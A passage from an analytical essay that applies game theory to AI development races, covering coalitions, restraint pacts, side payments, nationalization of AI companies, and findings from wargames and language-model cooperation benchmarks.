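| All three race | 13.3 | 13.3 | 60% | – |
| A and B merge, both projects race | 20 | 20 | 40% | 13.3 |
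| A and B sign a pact, C races | 13.3 | 53.3 | 20% | 26.7 |
| All three sign a pact | 33.3 | 33.3 | 0% | 53.3 |
| All three merge and go Safe | 33.3 | 33.3 | 0% | 20 |

The last column assumes that the leaver goes Fast, that other pact members keep their promise, and that whatever is left of a merger makes its own best choice.

The mergers are stable. If A leaves the two-member merger, it returns to a three-way race and gets 13.3. It would therefore accept any share of the merger's 40 that is larger than 13.3, so the merger could survive a split as uneven as two to one. The restraint pact is unstable because A can double its payoff to 26.7 by secretly going Fast while B keeps its word, which halves B's payoff to 6.7.

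In a race between two developers, the threat of returning to racing can sustain such a pact. Fudenberg and Koh show that two firms that watch each other's progress can both hold back without outside enforcement if the danger is high enough. The payoffs in the two-player baseline suggest why. A developer that cheats gets 64 until the other responds, but then both get 30, which is less than the 50 it got from restraint. The same threat doesn't work in the pact between A and B, because if A cheats and B responds by racing, A gets 13.3, the same as it gets by keeping its promise.

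The exact tie depends on the numbers chosen. If each Fast project added 25 points of risk instead of 20, pact members would get 12.5, compared with 8.3 in a full race, and the threat would have some force. At 15 points, they would get 14.2 instead of 18.3 and would not sign. In all three cases, an outsider who keeps racing gets most of the benefit of the pact. With the original numbers, C gains 40 points from the pact and could give A and B part of that gain to stay in it.

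### Why the merger lowers the risk

The merger result hardly depends on pooling resources. Even if the combined project loses much of its speed, A and B do at least as well as in the full race provided their combined Fast weight is 3.2 or more, which is less than the 4 that either had alone.

The gain from merging depends on counting the merged pair as one project when calculating risk. If the pair added 40 points to the risk when racing, as A and B did in total before merging, it would get 100 × 8/12 × 0.4 = 26.7, or 13.3 for each member. The risk would again be 60%, and nobody would gain from the merger.

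Even then, the merger could help if the merged organisation could play Fast with one half and Safe with the other. It would have a weight of 5 and add only 20 points of risk, and the total risk would be 40%. It would get 33.3, or 16.7 for each member. The merged organisation would choose this split because the danger each half creates for the other now reduces its own payoff. But C would get 26.7, so each developer would prefer to stay out and let the other two merge.

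It is an open question whether real danger grows with the number of projects or with the total amount of work. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) analyzes both possibilities. In Gan's model, each lab chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. Arriving early improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab wipes out every lab's stake. Gan sets the model's numbers to match an illustrative scenario from the AI Futures Project in which three racing labs run a 75% risk of catastrophe.

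In Gan's main version, the number of labs doesn't change the total danger at any given speed. Risk still rises from 53% with two labs to 75% with three and 81% with four or five, entirely because the labs' incentives change. With two labs instead of three, each lab bears half of the danger it creates rather than a third, and it has fewer competitors to take the prize from. It therefore spends 11% of its computing power on capability research rather than 50%. When Gan fixes the danger per lab instead, total risk also rises with each lab added, from one to five.

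In Gan's model, going from three labs to two is more like closing a lab than merging two, because the missing lab's computing power disappears. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) come closer to modelling a merger in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* by keeping the industry's total resources fixed. They find that when more firms share those resources, more goes to speed and less to safety, and that consolidation can improve welfare in some environments. The formula in *Racing to the Precipice* also gives a lower risk with fewer teams. With μ and e both equal to 1, going from three teams to two lowers the chance of disaster from 67% to 50%, even though the formula counts only the winner's carelessness. Counting risk by project therefore changes the size of the merger result, but not its direction.

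### What each coalition could insist on

Checking only whether a single member would leave a coalition can miss a group that would leave together. Cooperative game theory handles groups by leaving out actions and giving each possible coalition S a value v(S), the total its members could secure for themselves. It then considers how everyone might divide the value of the full coalition. A division is in the core if every group gets at least what it could secure alone. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes this condition in terms of what each member could insist on, rather than what it contributed.

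If developers can merge, the full coalition of A, B and C is worth 100, because a project with no rivals goes Safe and wins for certain. A merged pair facing the third developer is worth 40. A developer facing a merged pair is worth 20. A division x is therefore in the core if

x_A + x_B + x_C = 100, every pair gets at least 40, and each developer gets at least 20.

Any division that gives each developer between 20 and 60 meets these conditions, so there is plenty of room for a deal.

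The core can also be empty. If any two developers could shut out the third, perhaps by cutting off its supply of chips, a pair would be worth much more than 40. Adding up the conditions for the three pairs counts each developer's share twice, so a split can satisfy all three only if the pairs' values total no more than 200, or 66.7 each. If each pair is worth more than that, some two developers can always improve on any three-way split. C could tempt A away from B, B could then make A a better offer, and no agreement would last.

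These values rest on an unstated assumption about how outsiders react. A developer on its own gets 20 if the other two merge but only 13.3 if they stay apart. The payoff from breaking a pact between all three also depends on how the others react. One developer that breaks it gets 53.3 if the other two keep their promises, but 13.3 if they start racing too. Two developers that break it together get only 26.7 each, less than the 33.3 each had under the pact, so in this case a lone defector is a bigger problem than a pair.

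*Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) calls an arrangement Nash-stable if no single member would rather switch to another coalition, and core-stable if no group could leave in a way that benefits everyone in the group. The merger of A and B is not core-stable, because all three developers would be better off in one project.

In Intelligence Rising, however, coalitions usually stop merging once there are two blocs, which suggests that the model leaves something out. The missing factor is likely the value members place on their autonomy. The facilitators came to think that a good ending often requires a guarantee of each state's independence, because a state may see a rival's deployment of radically transformative AI as a threat to its existence. A modeller could include the value of independence in the payoffs. Moving from two blocs to one project raises the total payoff from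 60 to 100, so the full merger would fail if the members together valued their lost independence at more than 40.

### Leaving the effort to others

A member can also stay in a coalition but do less than its share, which economists call free riding. In an ordinary contest, an ally has a reason to let its partners do the work if it bears the full burden of its own effort but receives only part of the prize.

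Free riding within a coalition can make an AI race safer or more dangerous, depending on what the members leave to each other. Suppose A and B agree to split any prize equally but keep their own laboratories and choose their own speeds, while C races. If both A and B go Fast, each gets 13.3. If only one of them does, each gets 16.7, because they lose some chance of winning but avoid 20 percentage points of risk. Each is therefore willing to leave the racing to the other, and the total risk is 40% instead of 60%.

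Members of a restraint pact rely on each other to be cautious. The same happens in Gan's model, where a lab that speeds up keeps all the benefit of arriving earlier but, with three labs, bears only a third of the added danger. Under a common rule, the labs would accept another month's delay if it lowered the cumulative hazard by 0.25 percentage points, whereas racing labs would accept it only for a reduction of 8.3 points. Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge on speed wouldn't hold, and that one lab's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds everyone.

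The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, commits its members to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit their speed, so Gan's model predicts that it won't slow the race. It could still make the race less dangerous by getting companies to do more safety work. If every lab raised the share of computing power it spends on safety from 5% to 25%, the risk with three labs would fall from 75% to about 54%, even though the labs would race faster and offset part of the gain.

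In Intelligence Rising, companies close to radically transformative AI also either ignore safety until the very end or try to get governments to fund or coordinate it, according to Gruetzemacher and colleagues. In almost all games, the facilitator explicitly offered the deploying team the chance to wait, but no team delayed because of imminent safety concerns. The facilitators think joint safety arrangements are worth having even if some members free ride, because the research still gets done.

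### More companies without coalitions

Part of the effect of C's arrival comes from the number of racers rather than from coalitions. In the baseline model, adding a third racer raises the risk from 40% to 60% before anyone makes a deal, and the merger of A and B only brings it back to 40%. An experiment that adds companies but doesn't let them team up could show whether players respond to the number of competitors alone.

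Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, ran such an experiment with language models as the players. They started from a two-player race that Domingos and Han had run with people. In each round, a company chooses Safe and advances by 1, or chooses Unsafe and advances by 1.5. The race lasts at least five rounds, then has a 20% chance of ending after each one. The company ahead at the end wins a prize of 100 but may then lose everything, a risk that grows with the share of its choices that were Unsafe. Pham and colleagues extended the race to three, four and five companies and ran 180 races with two small OpenAI models, each playing against copies of itself.

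| Model | 3 companies | 4 companies | 5 companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano, share of Unsafe choices | 16.2% | 26.8% | 21.9% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, share of Unsafe choices | 83.7% | 87.0% | 84.0% |

Neither model became steadily more reckless as the number of companies grew. Pham and colleagues don't treat these figures as the effect of group size, because adding companies also lengthened the prompt and changed the payoffs. By their formula, when every company chooses Safe in a round, each earns 1 if there are two companies, about 0.33 if there are three, 0 if there are four, and −0.2 if there are five. There were also only ten races for each combination of model, group size and risk level, and no matching two-company condition.

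The models' behaviour depended far more on their instructions than on the number of rivals. Companies in the lead chose Unsafe about 3% of the time when the prompt described GPT-5.4-nano's executive as very cautious, and 99% of the time when it described the executive as very willing to take risks. Pham and colleagues also tested how well a different model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, understood the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22% of the time.

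The experiment is weak evidence about how people would react to a third company. It provides no evidence about coalitions, because the companies cannot communicate. It also doesn't model a shared disaster. Only a winner can suffer the setback, so one company's caution doesn't protect the others. A better test would use people, keep the payoffs comparable as the group grows, and allow deals in half of the sessions.

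### Coalitions of states

Nobody appears to have published a formal model in 2025 or 2026 in which states choose which side of an AI race to join. Most models from those years have two players. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, covers sabotage, pre-emptive strikes and repeated play, but only between the United States and China. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) allows for blocs but treats each one as a single player. It evaluates agreements by how much the first defector would improve its chance of winning. The pact between A and B does badly by that standard, because a cheating member's chance of winning rises from 17% to 44% if there is no disaster.

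Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, defend the two-state assumption on the grounds that computing infrastructure and talent are highly concentrated. They also let losing control of AI be worse than losing the race, whereas both are worth 0 in the baseline model. This can make a restraint pact hold without a third party to enforce it. If each developer loses more than about 67 points in a disaster, A and B keep their pact even while C races. If each loses more than 100, the value of the whole prize, C also prefers to stop as long as the other two have stopped.

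Policy writers have made bolder proposals about membership than modellers have. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a restraint pact led by the United States and China, and tries to address the outsider problem by verifying that nobody else is advancing either. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) proposes that democracies form a supply-chain coalition that admits AI services to its markets only if they meet verifiable safety standards. In the three-developer model, this entry rule amounts to a smaller prize for a Fast winner. If A and B are already holding back, C would join them once racing meant losing more than 37.5% of the prize.

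Oxford Martin School's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* argues that mid-sized economies could challenge the leading AI states if they combined their resources. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* questions whether they could reach the necessary scale, since five American technology companies expect to make more than $700 billion of capital investments in 2026, which no coalition of middle powers could match. Such a coalition would also differ from the merger of A and B, because its members are not racing yet. If it joined the two-developer baseline and raced with a Fast weight of 1, a quarter of what A and B each have, its expected payoff would be only 4.4, but it would raise the risk of disaster from 40% to 60% and cut the expected payoffs of A and B from 30 to 17.8 each. An entrant that stayed Safe would add no risk, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues include cautious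 public entry among the policies that can improve welfare.

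## Side payments between rivals

In the three-developer model, C gains 40 points from the restraint pact between A and B, and could sustain the pact by sharing that gain. If C gives A and B just over 13.3 points each for going Safe, neither has a reason to race, and all three end up with about 26.7, twice what they get in a full race. A side payment like this can be money, computing power, legal favours or a share of later gains, as long as one party gives it in return for another's choice.

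### What players buy from one another

Facilitators of Intelligence Rising mostly remember exchanges between a company and its own government. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that in quite a few games the American technology companies agree to develop autonomous weapons in exchange for government resources. The government team approaches the companies because they have more research capacity. The offer starts an argument within the company team, which sometimes refuses. Companies that accept often do the work in secret. Companies also bargain with the government for lighter regulation and safety funding. The facilitators were not surprised that the US government has to offer something in return for cooperation, since the companies' research capacity and ready cash grow during the game to match or exceed the government's.

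These bargains have different effects in a race model. Paying for weapons work gives a company resources without asking it to slow down, so it resembles the state backing that left the risk of disaster at 40%. Lighter regulation affects the race only if the company promises something about its speed or safety in return. Paying for safety can lower the risk directly. If a government pays each developer in the baseline model just over 14 points to go Safe, it spends about 28 points and removes 40 percentage points of risk, which is worthwhile if it would lose more than 70 points in a disaster. A coder should therefore record both who paid whom and what the payment was for.

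A participant in two of the AI Futures Project's exercises, in which the AI is also a player, described how rival states bargained. In the first, which the humans won, the US government was unusually competent and worried about AI, and it led an international agreement to pause development. If the talks failed, the United States could expect to win the race at some risk of losing control of its AI. China was therefore ready to accept almost any deal that gave it a share of the later gains, and it couldn't persuade even economic partners such as Brazil to back a counterproposal. In the second, which the AIs won, China was the competent and worried party, but it was behind in computing power and had nothing to offer the United States, which was in the lead and did not want a deal.

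The baseline model reproduces the first result if the leader, A, has the doubled weights from the section on coalitions. If both go Safe, A can expect 66.7 and B 33.3, compared with 40 and 20 in a full race. B does better under any binding pause that leaves it with more than 20, and A gains enough from a pause to offer one.

The second result is harder to reproduce. If A ignores the risk of disaster, it values a full race and a pause equally, at 66.7, so a small payment should win its consent, and B could pay up to 13.3. On these numbers, China did have something to offer. A modeller who trusts the exercise would have to add whatever prevented the deal. Perhaps the United States feared that China would catch up during a pause, or China could pay only with a share of a prize it would probably not win. One participant's account of two games is too little evidence to settle this. Another person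 involved thought China could have pushed harder for a deal, though there was little time because the scenario starts only about nine months before superintelligence.

### Payments in the baseline model

With equal developers again, each gains 14 points by going Fast instead of Safe, whatever the other does. Its payoff rises from 50 to 64 if the other goes Safe, and from 16 to 30 if the other goes Fast. Suppose each signs a binding promise to pay the other 15 points for going Safe.

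| | B goes Safe | B goes Fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes Safe** | A 50, B 50 | A 31, B 49 |
| **A goes Fast** | A 49, B 31 | A 30, B 30 |

Safe is now the better choice whatever the other developer does, and the risk of disaster falls to zero. Any promise above 14 has the same effect. Each developer pays 15 and receives 15, so the promises cost nothing on balance.

If only A promises to pay its rival not to race, A keeps racing. At a price of 14, A gets 64 − 14 = 50 and B gets 16 + 14 = 30. B would also get 30 in a full race, so A has to pay slightly more than 14 to persuade B to drop out. A would pay up to 34 rather than face a full race, and at a price of 24 each developer gets 40. B's withdrawal lowers the risk from 40% to 20%, whereas two-sided payments end the race.

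All of this assumes that the promises are binding. When A pays with a share of its later gains, B gives up most of its chance of winning long before the payment is due. A can pay only if it wins and there is no disaster, which happens 64% of the time, so it must promise about 22% of the prize to make a payment worth 14 on average. When the payment is due, A could break its promise, as parties to other agreements do, and it is unclear who could make it pay, since it would control the most powerful AI in the world.

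### When both sides can write promises

Even perfectly enforceable promises may not produce the best outcome. In *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, the economists Jackson and Wilkie (2000) study what happens when players can make binding offers before a game to pay one another depending on what everyone does. The journal version (2005) reports that players do not always reach the efficient outcome, the one with the largest total payoff, "despite complete information and costless contracting". This happens because each player writes promises to steer the game to its own advantage.

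A player can also use a promise of payment to commit itself to a move. Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments*, illustrate this with a version of Chicken, the game in which two drivers head towards each other. If the first driver swerves and the second goes straight, they get 1 and 2, the best total available. If the first goes straight and the second swerves, they get 2 and 0. If they crash, each loses 10. The first driver promises to pay the second 20 if the first swerves and the second doesn't. Swerving while the second goes straight would now leave the first driver with -19, which is worse than crashing, so going straight is its better choice whatever the second does. The second driver then has to swerve to avoid a crash. The first gets 2 instead of 1 without paying anything, but the total falls from 3 to 2.

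The same trick can undo mutual promises in a prisoner's dilemma. In an example by Jackson and Wilkie, two people decide whether to contribute to something they both use. Each gets 2 if both contribute and 0 if neither does. If only one contributes, that person loses 1 and the other gets 4. If each promised to pay the other just over 2 for contributing, both would contribute. But the first person can do better by promising the second a large payment if the first contributes, which makes it clear that the first won't, and just over 1 if the second contributes. The second then contributes, because the payment leaves them slightly above zero. The first keeps almost 3 instead of 2, so the mutual promises don't last.

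In the baseline model, a developer that commits itself to racing and buys the other out for 14 keeps 50, exactly what it would get if both went Safe, so it would neither gain nor lose by upsetting the mutual promises. This tie holds whatever the advantage of speed or the size of the risk, provided that each Fast project adds the same amount of danger. If racing each other made the developers more careless, raising their combined risk from 40% to 50%, each would get only 25 from a full race. Either could then buy the other out for 9 and keep 55, so each would prefer being the buyer to mutual restraint. If both tried this at once, they would both have committed themselves to racing. If the two risks were instead independent, the combined risk would be 36% and a buyer would keep only 48, so both would prefer mutual restraint.

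A modeller cannot just add a payment term and assume that the developers will choose the helpful amounts. The model also needs a stage in which they choose their promises, with rules about what they may promise and in what order. Geffner and colleagues show how much those rules matter with a scheme in which players make public, binding promises in small steps, with a limit on each step, and continue only while everyone agrees. No single step is large enough to overturn the original equilibrium, so if a player tries to grab an advantage, the others stop and return to that equilibrium. The scheme can support nearly any division of the largest total payoff that leaves everyone better off than in the original equilibrium. Geffner and colleagues compare it to disarmament talks in which both sides give up weapons a few at a time. The players still have to agree on one division, which the proof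 does not guarantee.

The order of promises also matters when one player knows something that the other needs to know before acting. *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments* (2026) studies this situation, which might arise if a developer knew more than its rival about how dangerous a system was. It finds that letting both sides promise payments can produce a lower total payoff than letting only the informed side do so. If the informed side commits first, it restores the total it could guarantee by promising alone, though the outcome may still not be the best possible.

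### A broker that taxes its deals

Jackson and Wilkie expect institutions such as limits on contracts, agents who hold a bond, or binding adjudication by a third party to emerge where private promises fail. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) proposes a broker that arranges deals between AI developers and charges a fee on each one. A Pigouvian tax makes people pay for the harm their activity does to others.

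The proposal builds on a 2025 race model by Tan, in which the value V of an AI project moves at random around a trend and each developer decides when to deploy. Deployment costs I and is safe with probability π, which rises with the time spent on safety research. The runner-up gets a share S of the value, and a disaster costs each developer D. Going first beats going second once V exceeds

I ÷ ((1 − 2S)π).

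But going first is worth more than nothing only once V exceeds

(I + (1 − π)D) ÷ ((1 − S)π).

D is missing from the first formula because a disaster hurts the runner-up as much as the leader. When D is large, developers rush to deploy over a range of values where they expect to lose by doing so, which Tan calls the Suicide Region. With the invented numbers I = 10, D = 100, S = 0.2 and π = 0.8, this range runs from about 21 to 47. It disappears once π reaches about 0.97.

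Kapelko's broker finds developers that could usefully share computing power, data or research results. Sharing makes both projects more valuable but brings deployment closer, which leaves less time for safety research. The broker therefore sets its fee equal to the expected extra damage and spends the money on alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what their developers intend. That research raises π and narrows the dangerous range.

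Nobody has to take part, so the fee must be lower than both the value of the deal and the cost of arranging it without the broker. Something must also stop two developers from cutting out the broker once it has introduced them. Kapelko proposes excluding developers who do this from future deals, which works if those deals are worth more to them than the fee they would save. Kapelko proves that the dangerous range closes in finite time if deals keep coming and the research does little to make AI more capable. If the research increases capabilities too much, arranging more deals won't make the scheme work.

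There is another difficulty in Kapelko's formulas. The value of a deal and the correct fee both grow in proportion to how much the developers gain by sharing, so the size of the deal cancels out. Two developers with values V₁ and V₂ will pay the full fee only if

D < μe^(λτ)(V₁ + V₂) ÷ (2λ),

where μ is the trend growth in value, λ is the rate at which safety research makes progress, and τ is the time spent on it. If μ is 10% a year, λ is 0.5 a year and τ is two years, D has to be less than about 27% of the two developers' combined value. Kapelko expects developers to take part by a wide margin when the fee is moderate, but a moderate fee would not cover the damage from a catastrophe.

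The matchmaker also differs from a payment between A and B, because the fee goes to a research fund and nobody gets paid to slow down. In the baseline model, the research would lower the risk from each Fast project. If it halved that risk to 10 percentage points, both developers would still race, with a total risk of 20% and an expected payoff of 40 each. The total risk is also 20% when one developer buys the other out, and the payoffs are the same if the price is 24.

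### Language models offered payments

Researchers have tried side payments on language models, though not in a full strategy game. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,535 short scenarios with the structure of simple two-player games. In one, a defence minister must decide whether to accept limits on autonomous weapons while a rival makes the same choice. The researchers tested 15 models, each playing against itself. In the 490 scenarios built as prisoner's dilemmas, both sides cooperated 47% of the time on average.

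The researchers then tested six of the models with a few sentences added to each scenario, describing one of five arrangements. In the side-payment version, the other party offered "significant compensation" if the model chose a specific action, which was part of a good joint outcome. All five arrangements raised the frequency of the outcome with the highest total payoff from a baseline of 62%, with gains ranging from 3 percentage points for contracts to 31 for a mediator who recommended an action.

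Side payments also lowered the rate of equilibrium play by 5 points. Cobben and colleagues define equilibrium by the original payoffs, and a payment in a prisoner's dilemma is supposed to move players away from that equilibrium, so the drop isn't a sign that the models reasoned badly.

The test shows that models respond to the description of a payment, but it provides little evidence about how they would bargain. The offer didn't specify an amount, and its basic wording stated only that the payment made cooperation more profitable than any alternative. The models did not have to decide what to offer, which is the stage where Jackson and Wilkie's problem arises. Their willingness to cooperate also depended heavily on the story. When the researchers removed the story and showed only the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemmas, the models played the equilibrium about 91% of the time.

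*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the transfer calculation above because its contracts change the payoffs. Six models played four social dilemmas against one another and consistently defected when the games were unmodified. The researchers then tried repeated play, reputations, a mediator that could act for the players, and contracts under which players pay each other depending on their actions. Contracts and mediation produced the most cooperation.

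Contracts did much worse in the test by Cobben and colleagues, probably because "contract" meant something different there. Each model was told that the other party had bound itself to a certain action, but remained free to take advantage of that. In scenarios based on Chicken, each model was told that the other side would swerve, and the share of games ending in a crash rose from 6% to 38%. A one-sided promise to go Safe has the same weakness in the baseline race model.

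## Nationalization of AI companies

A government can order AI companies on its territory to slow down, or take them over and set the pace itself, instead of bargaining with them. In most games of Intelligence Rising, though, states compete through their companies by funding them, buying their services or forming partnerships with them. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that states compete directly in a large minority of games. Because the companies are ahead in AI research, a state that wants to compete directly often has to nationalize one first.

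### Takeovers in Intelligence Rising

The Chinese team finds nationalization much easier. Its company usually supports the state when asked, so the facilitators regard Chinese companies as partly nationalized from the start. A formal takeover can still matter. In one example, China nationalizes Baidu and gains enough cyber power for a decisive advantage.

US teams tend to try nationalizing AI companies late in the game, when the companies have enough money and influence to resist. The result is often a partnership in which the company decides whether to deploy radically transformative AI and the state keeps the military power to protect it. US teams very rarely use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private companies' production for national defence.

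Some of this difference comes from the facilitators' rulings. When a US team tries to nationalize a company, the facilitator may demand extra dice checks, such as one for opposition in Congress and a soft power contest for the company's legal challenge. These are reasonable assumptions about American politics, but a record of failed US takeovers can't confirm them, because the facilitators built them into the game. A coder should therefore count attempts, which show what players wanted to do, separately from successes, which also depend on the dice and on facilitators who did not all handle nationalization the same way.

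### Four moves under one name

Gruetzemacher and colleagues include public-private partnerships in their definition of nationalization when they give the figure of a "large minority of games," so the figure doesn't count only takeovers. Their examples also include the US government taking a majority stake in Microsoft's AI division, which is neither a full takeover nor an ordinary partnership. A government can also issue binding orders to a company without owning any of it. A codebook should separate these moves because they change different parts of a race model.

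| Label | What the state gets | Who then sets the company's speed | Change to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seizure | The whole company | The state | The company is no longer a player |
| Majority stake | Control, with other owners keeping a share | The state | The company is no longer a player, and the state shares the prize |
| Partnership | A share in a project or its results | The company | Payoffs or weights change |
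| Binding order | Obedience on one point | The company, within limits | The company loses an action |

The coder classifies the move by who has final say over speed and deployment afterward. A state with 51% of the shares might still leave the managers in charge, in which case the coder would record a partnership.

Implicit nationalization is harder to code. If the Chinese company's players do what the Chinese government's players want, nobody makes a move that a coder could label. The US government has to keep trying to control its companies, so an analyst who counted only moves might conclude that it intervenes more. One remedy is to record, for each game, whether the company ever acted against its government's wishes.

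### The state as a player

To add a takeover to the baseline model, suppose A and B are companies in the same country and add their government as a third player. In the simplest version, the government's payoff is the sum of the companies' payoffs, since the country benefits whichever of them wins. Only the government can take over both companies and combine them into one project, at a cost c that covers legal battles, political opposition and disruption.

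If the state leaves the companies alone, both race and the state gets 30 + 30 = 60. If it takes them over, the combined project has no rival, so it chooses Safe and is certain to win. The state then gets 100 − c, so it does better by taking over if c is below 40.

A foreign developer, C, makes the takeover less attractive. In a three-way race each developer gets 13.3, so the state starts with 26.7. After a takeover, the national project and C both race. The project is worth 40, the same as the merged A and B earlier, so the state gets 40 − c.

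The takeover is now worthwhile only if c is below 13.3, and it reduces the risk of disaster from 60% to 40% instead of to zero. In this model, foreign competition cuts the benefit of nationalizing AI companies by two-thirds, even though it is probably the most familiar argument for doing so.

A race model can represent the extra dice checks as a probability of success, p. If the state loses c whether or not the attempt succeeds, it should try only if c is less than 40p, or 13.3p when it has a foreign rival. A US government that has to pass two checks, each with a 50% chance, succeeds a quarter of the time, so it should try only if c is below 10, or below 3.3 with a foreign rival. A team could reason this way and settle for a partnership without attempting a takeover.

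The cost c may also rise during the race, as the companies become richer and more influential. If c is 10 early on and 20 later, a state with a foreign rival should take over the companies early or not at all. US teams instead wait until later, perhaps because the prize and the danger both seem too remote in the early turns to justify a fight with the companies. A modeller could represent this by giving the state two chances to act and letting it learn more about the risk between them.

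Intelligence Rising, however, usually has only one company per country, so taking over that company does not reduce the number of projects. If A and B are in different countries, each state gets 30 from the race before a takeover and 30 − c afterwards, so neither has a reason to nationalize. Yet Gruetzemacher and colleagues think that nationalization, especially alongside international agreements, solves the coordination problem best and offers the greatest chance of success.

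One explanation is that states fear a disaster more than companies do. Suppose a state loses an additional L points in a disaster, for damage that a company would not count. Going Fast still gains the state's project 14 points but adds 20 percentage points of risk, so a state prefers Safe if L exceeds 70. If both states take over their companies and both have an L above 70, the race stops. The facilitators found that players generally portrayed companies as more irresponsible than either government. But no team of either kind ever delayed deployment because of an imminent safety concern, so a high L for states is at best a partial explanation. Nationalization may also help just by reducing the number of negotiating parties from four to two.

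### What a takeover adds to an order

A state that only wants its companies to slow down could order them to do so. The table compares its options when it has two domestic companies. The payoffs leave out the cost of each action and assume that the companies obey.

| State's action | No foreign rival: payoff (risk) | Foreign rival racing: payoff (risk) |
|---|---|---|
| Leave both companies alone | 60 (40%) | 26.7 (60%) |
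| Double both companies' weights | 60 (40%) | 32 (60%) |
| Order one company to go Safe | 80 (20%) | 33.3 (40%) |
| Order both companies to go Safe | 100 (0%) | 26.7 (20%) |
| Take over both companies | 100 (0%) | 40 (40%) |

Without a foreign rival, ordering both companies to go Safe achieves as much as taking them over, so the state should choose whichever costs less. With a foreign rival, taking them over is worth 13.3 points more, because the state can put both companies' resources into one fast project. This advantage depends on counting the merged companies as a single source of risk, as in the earlier merger between developers.

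The advantage also matters only to a state that wants to race. If the state would lose more than about 67 additional points in a disaster, it would run its nationalized project at Safe speed even with C racing. The payoff and the risk would then be the same as if it had ordered both companies to go Safe. On these assumptions, a cautious government has little reason to own companies that obey it. Its best argument for ownership would be that it can't see inside the laboratories to check whether they are obeying.

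### A threat that nobody carries out

The possibility of a takeover can change how the companies behave even if no takeover happens. Suppose there is no foreign rival, the companies choose their speeds first, and the state sees their choices in time to step in. A company gets nothing if the state seizes it. If both companies race, a takeover raises the state's payoff from 60 to 100 − c, a gain of 40 − c. If only one races, the state already gets 80, so the gain is only 20 − c.

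When c is below 20, the state takes over both companies if either one races. Neither company can do better by racing than by going Safe, and each gets 50 if both go Safe. When c is between 20 and 40, the state takes them over only if both race, in which case both get nothing. A company that races alone gets 64, and its rival gets 16. This is a version of the game Chicken, so one company will probably race while the other goes Safe, with a 20% risk of disaster. When c is above 40, the state would not carry out its threat, and both companies race as before.

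Compensation weakens the threat of nationalization. If c is between 20 and 40 and a company expects to receive 30 for its seized laboratory, it has no reason to give way and accept 16. The US Constitution requires the government to pay for private property it takes, so a model with an American government should include this payment.

An analyst who counts only nationalizations would miss the games in which the threat of nationalization works best, because they look like games in which the state did nothing. To find them, the analyst needs to label threats to nationalize separately and record what the company did after each one.

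### Requests for help

In RAND's Two Moonshots exercise, American players consider a company's request for state involvement. After the news of China's programme to achieve AGI within twelve months, a leading US company reports that it has passed a performance threshold that it claims represents AGI, and asks the government for direct support. In the six runs summarised by Predd, Chessen and Smith, participants often recommended capital investment and looser energy regulation, and they suggested giving laboratories access to proprietary, sensitive or even classified data. They also wanted a framework for the government and the companies to work together as the technology became more powerful.

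In the model, most of this corresponds to doubling the companies' weights. The state's payoff rises from 26.7 to 32, the gain comes entirely from C's payoff, and the risk of disaster stays at 60%. The exercise provides little evidence about whether the players would have taken over an unwilling company, because the company in the script was asking for help.

Players disagreed about how far to go, and their reasons suggest which payoffs a modeller should vary. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even if it meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American progress or counter China's. Others put safety first and would give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China. In the model, the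 disagreement about lasting advantage is about the size of the prize for winning, and the disagreement about safety is about the loss from a disaster, L.

The players also had to decide whether to believe the company. They wanted the government to be able to check technical claims about AI for itself, at home and abroad. This problem doesn't arise in the baseline model because everyone knows all the numbers, but a state that relies on a company's claims could easily intervene at the wrong time.

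### The failing national champion

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, fifteen to twenty senior officials played cabinet members during a crisis over FlowGPT, a fictional AI model that criminals were using for large-scale cyberattacks. The state had publicly backed and funded FlowGPT's developer. To act against this strategic asset, ministers would have to admit a failure of governance and accept political and economic damage.

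This suggests a payoff term that a modeller might not think of, the loss b from admitting a mistake. In the version with two domestic companies and no foreign rival, suppose a takeover reduces the state's payoff by 30, leaving it with 70. That is better than the 60 it gets from the race. But if the state has backed one of the companies and b is 15, intervening leaves it with 55, so it lets the race continue.

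It makes sense to keep b separate from c, because the ministers who approved the funding bear most of b, while the whole country runs the risk of disaster. A new government might not bear b at all. The term b also depends on the state's earlier decision whether to back a company, so a modeller should add that decision as a first stage. Money that helps the company at that stage makes the state more reluctant to restrain it later.

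The officials could not reliably assess FlowGPT's risks themselves and depended on the developer's voluntary assessments, which might be biased. If r is the risk, in percentage points, that each Fast project adds, a takeover gains the state 2r points before costs. If c is 30 and there is no embarrassment to avoid (b = 0), the state should take over when r is above 15. A developer that reports 10 when the true figure is 20 can therefore prevent a worthwhile takeover. If b is 15, r has to be above 22.5, so the state would stay out even if the developer reported the true figure of 20.

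Participants thought that public funding and procurement would also give governments leverage to demand more information from developers. Backing a national champion could therefore make a government better informed but less willing to act on what it learns, and the model would need to include both effects to show which is stronger.

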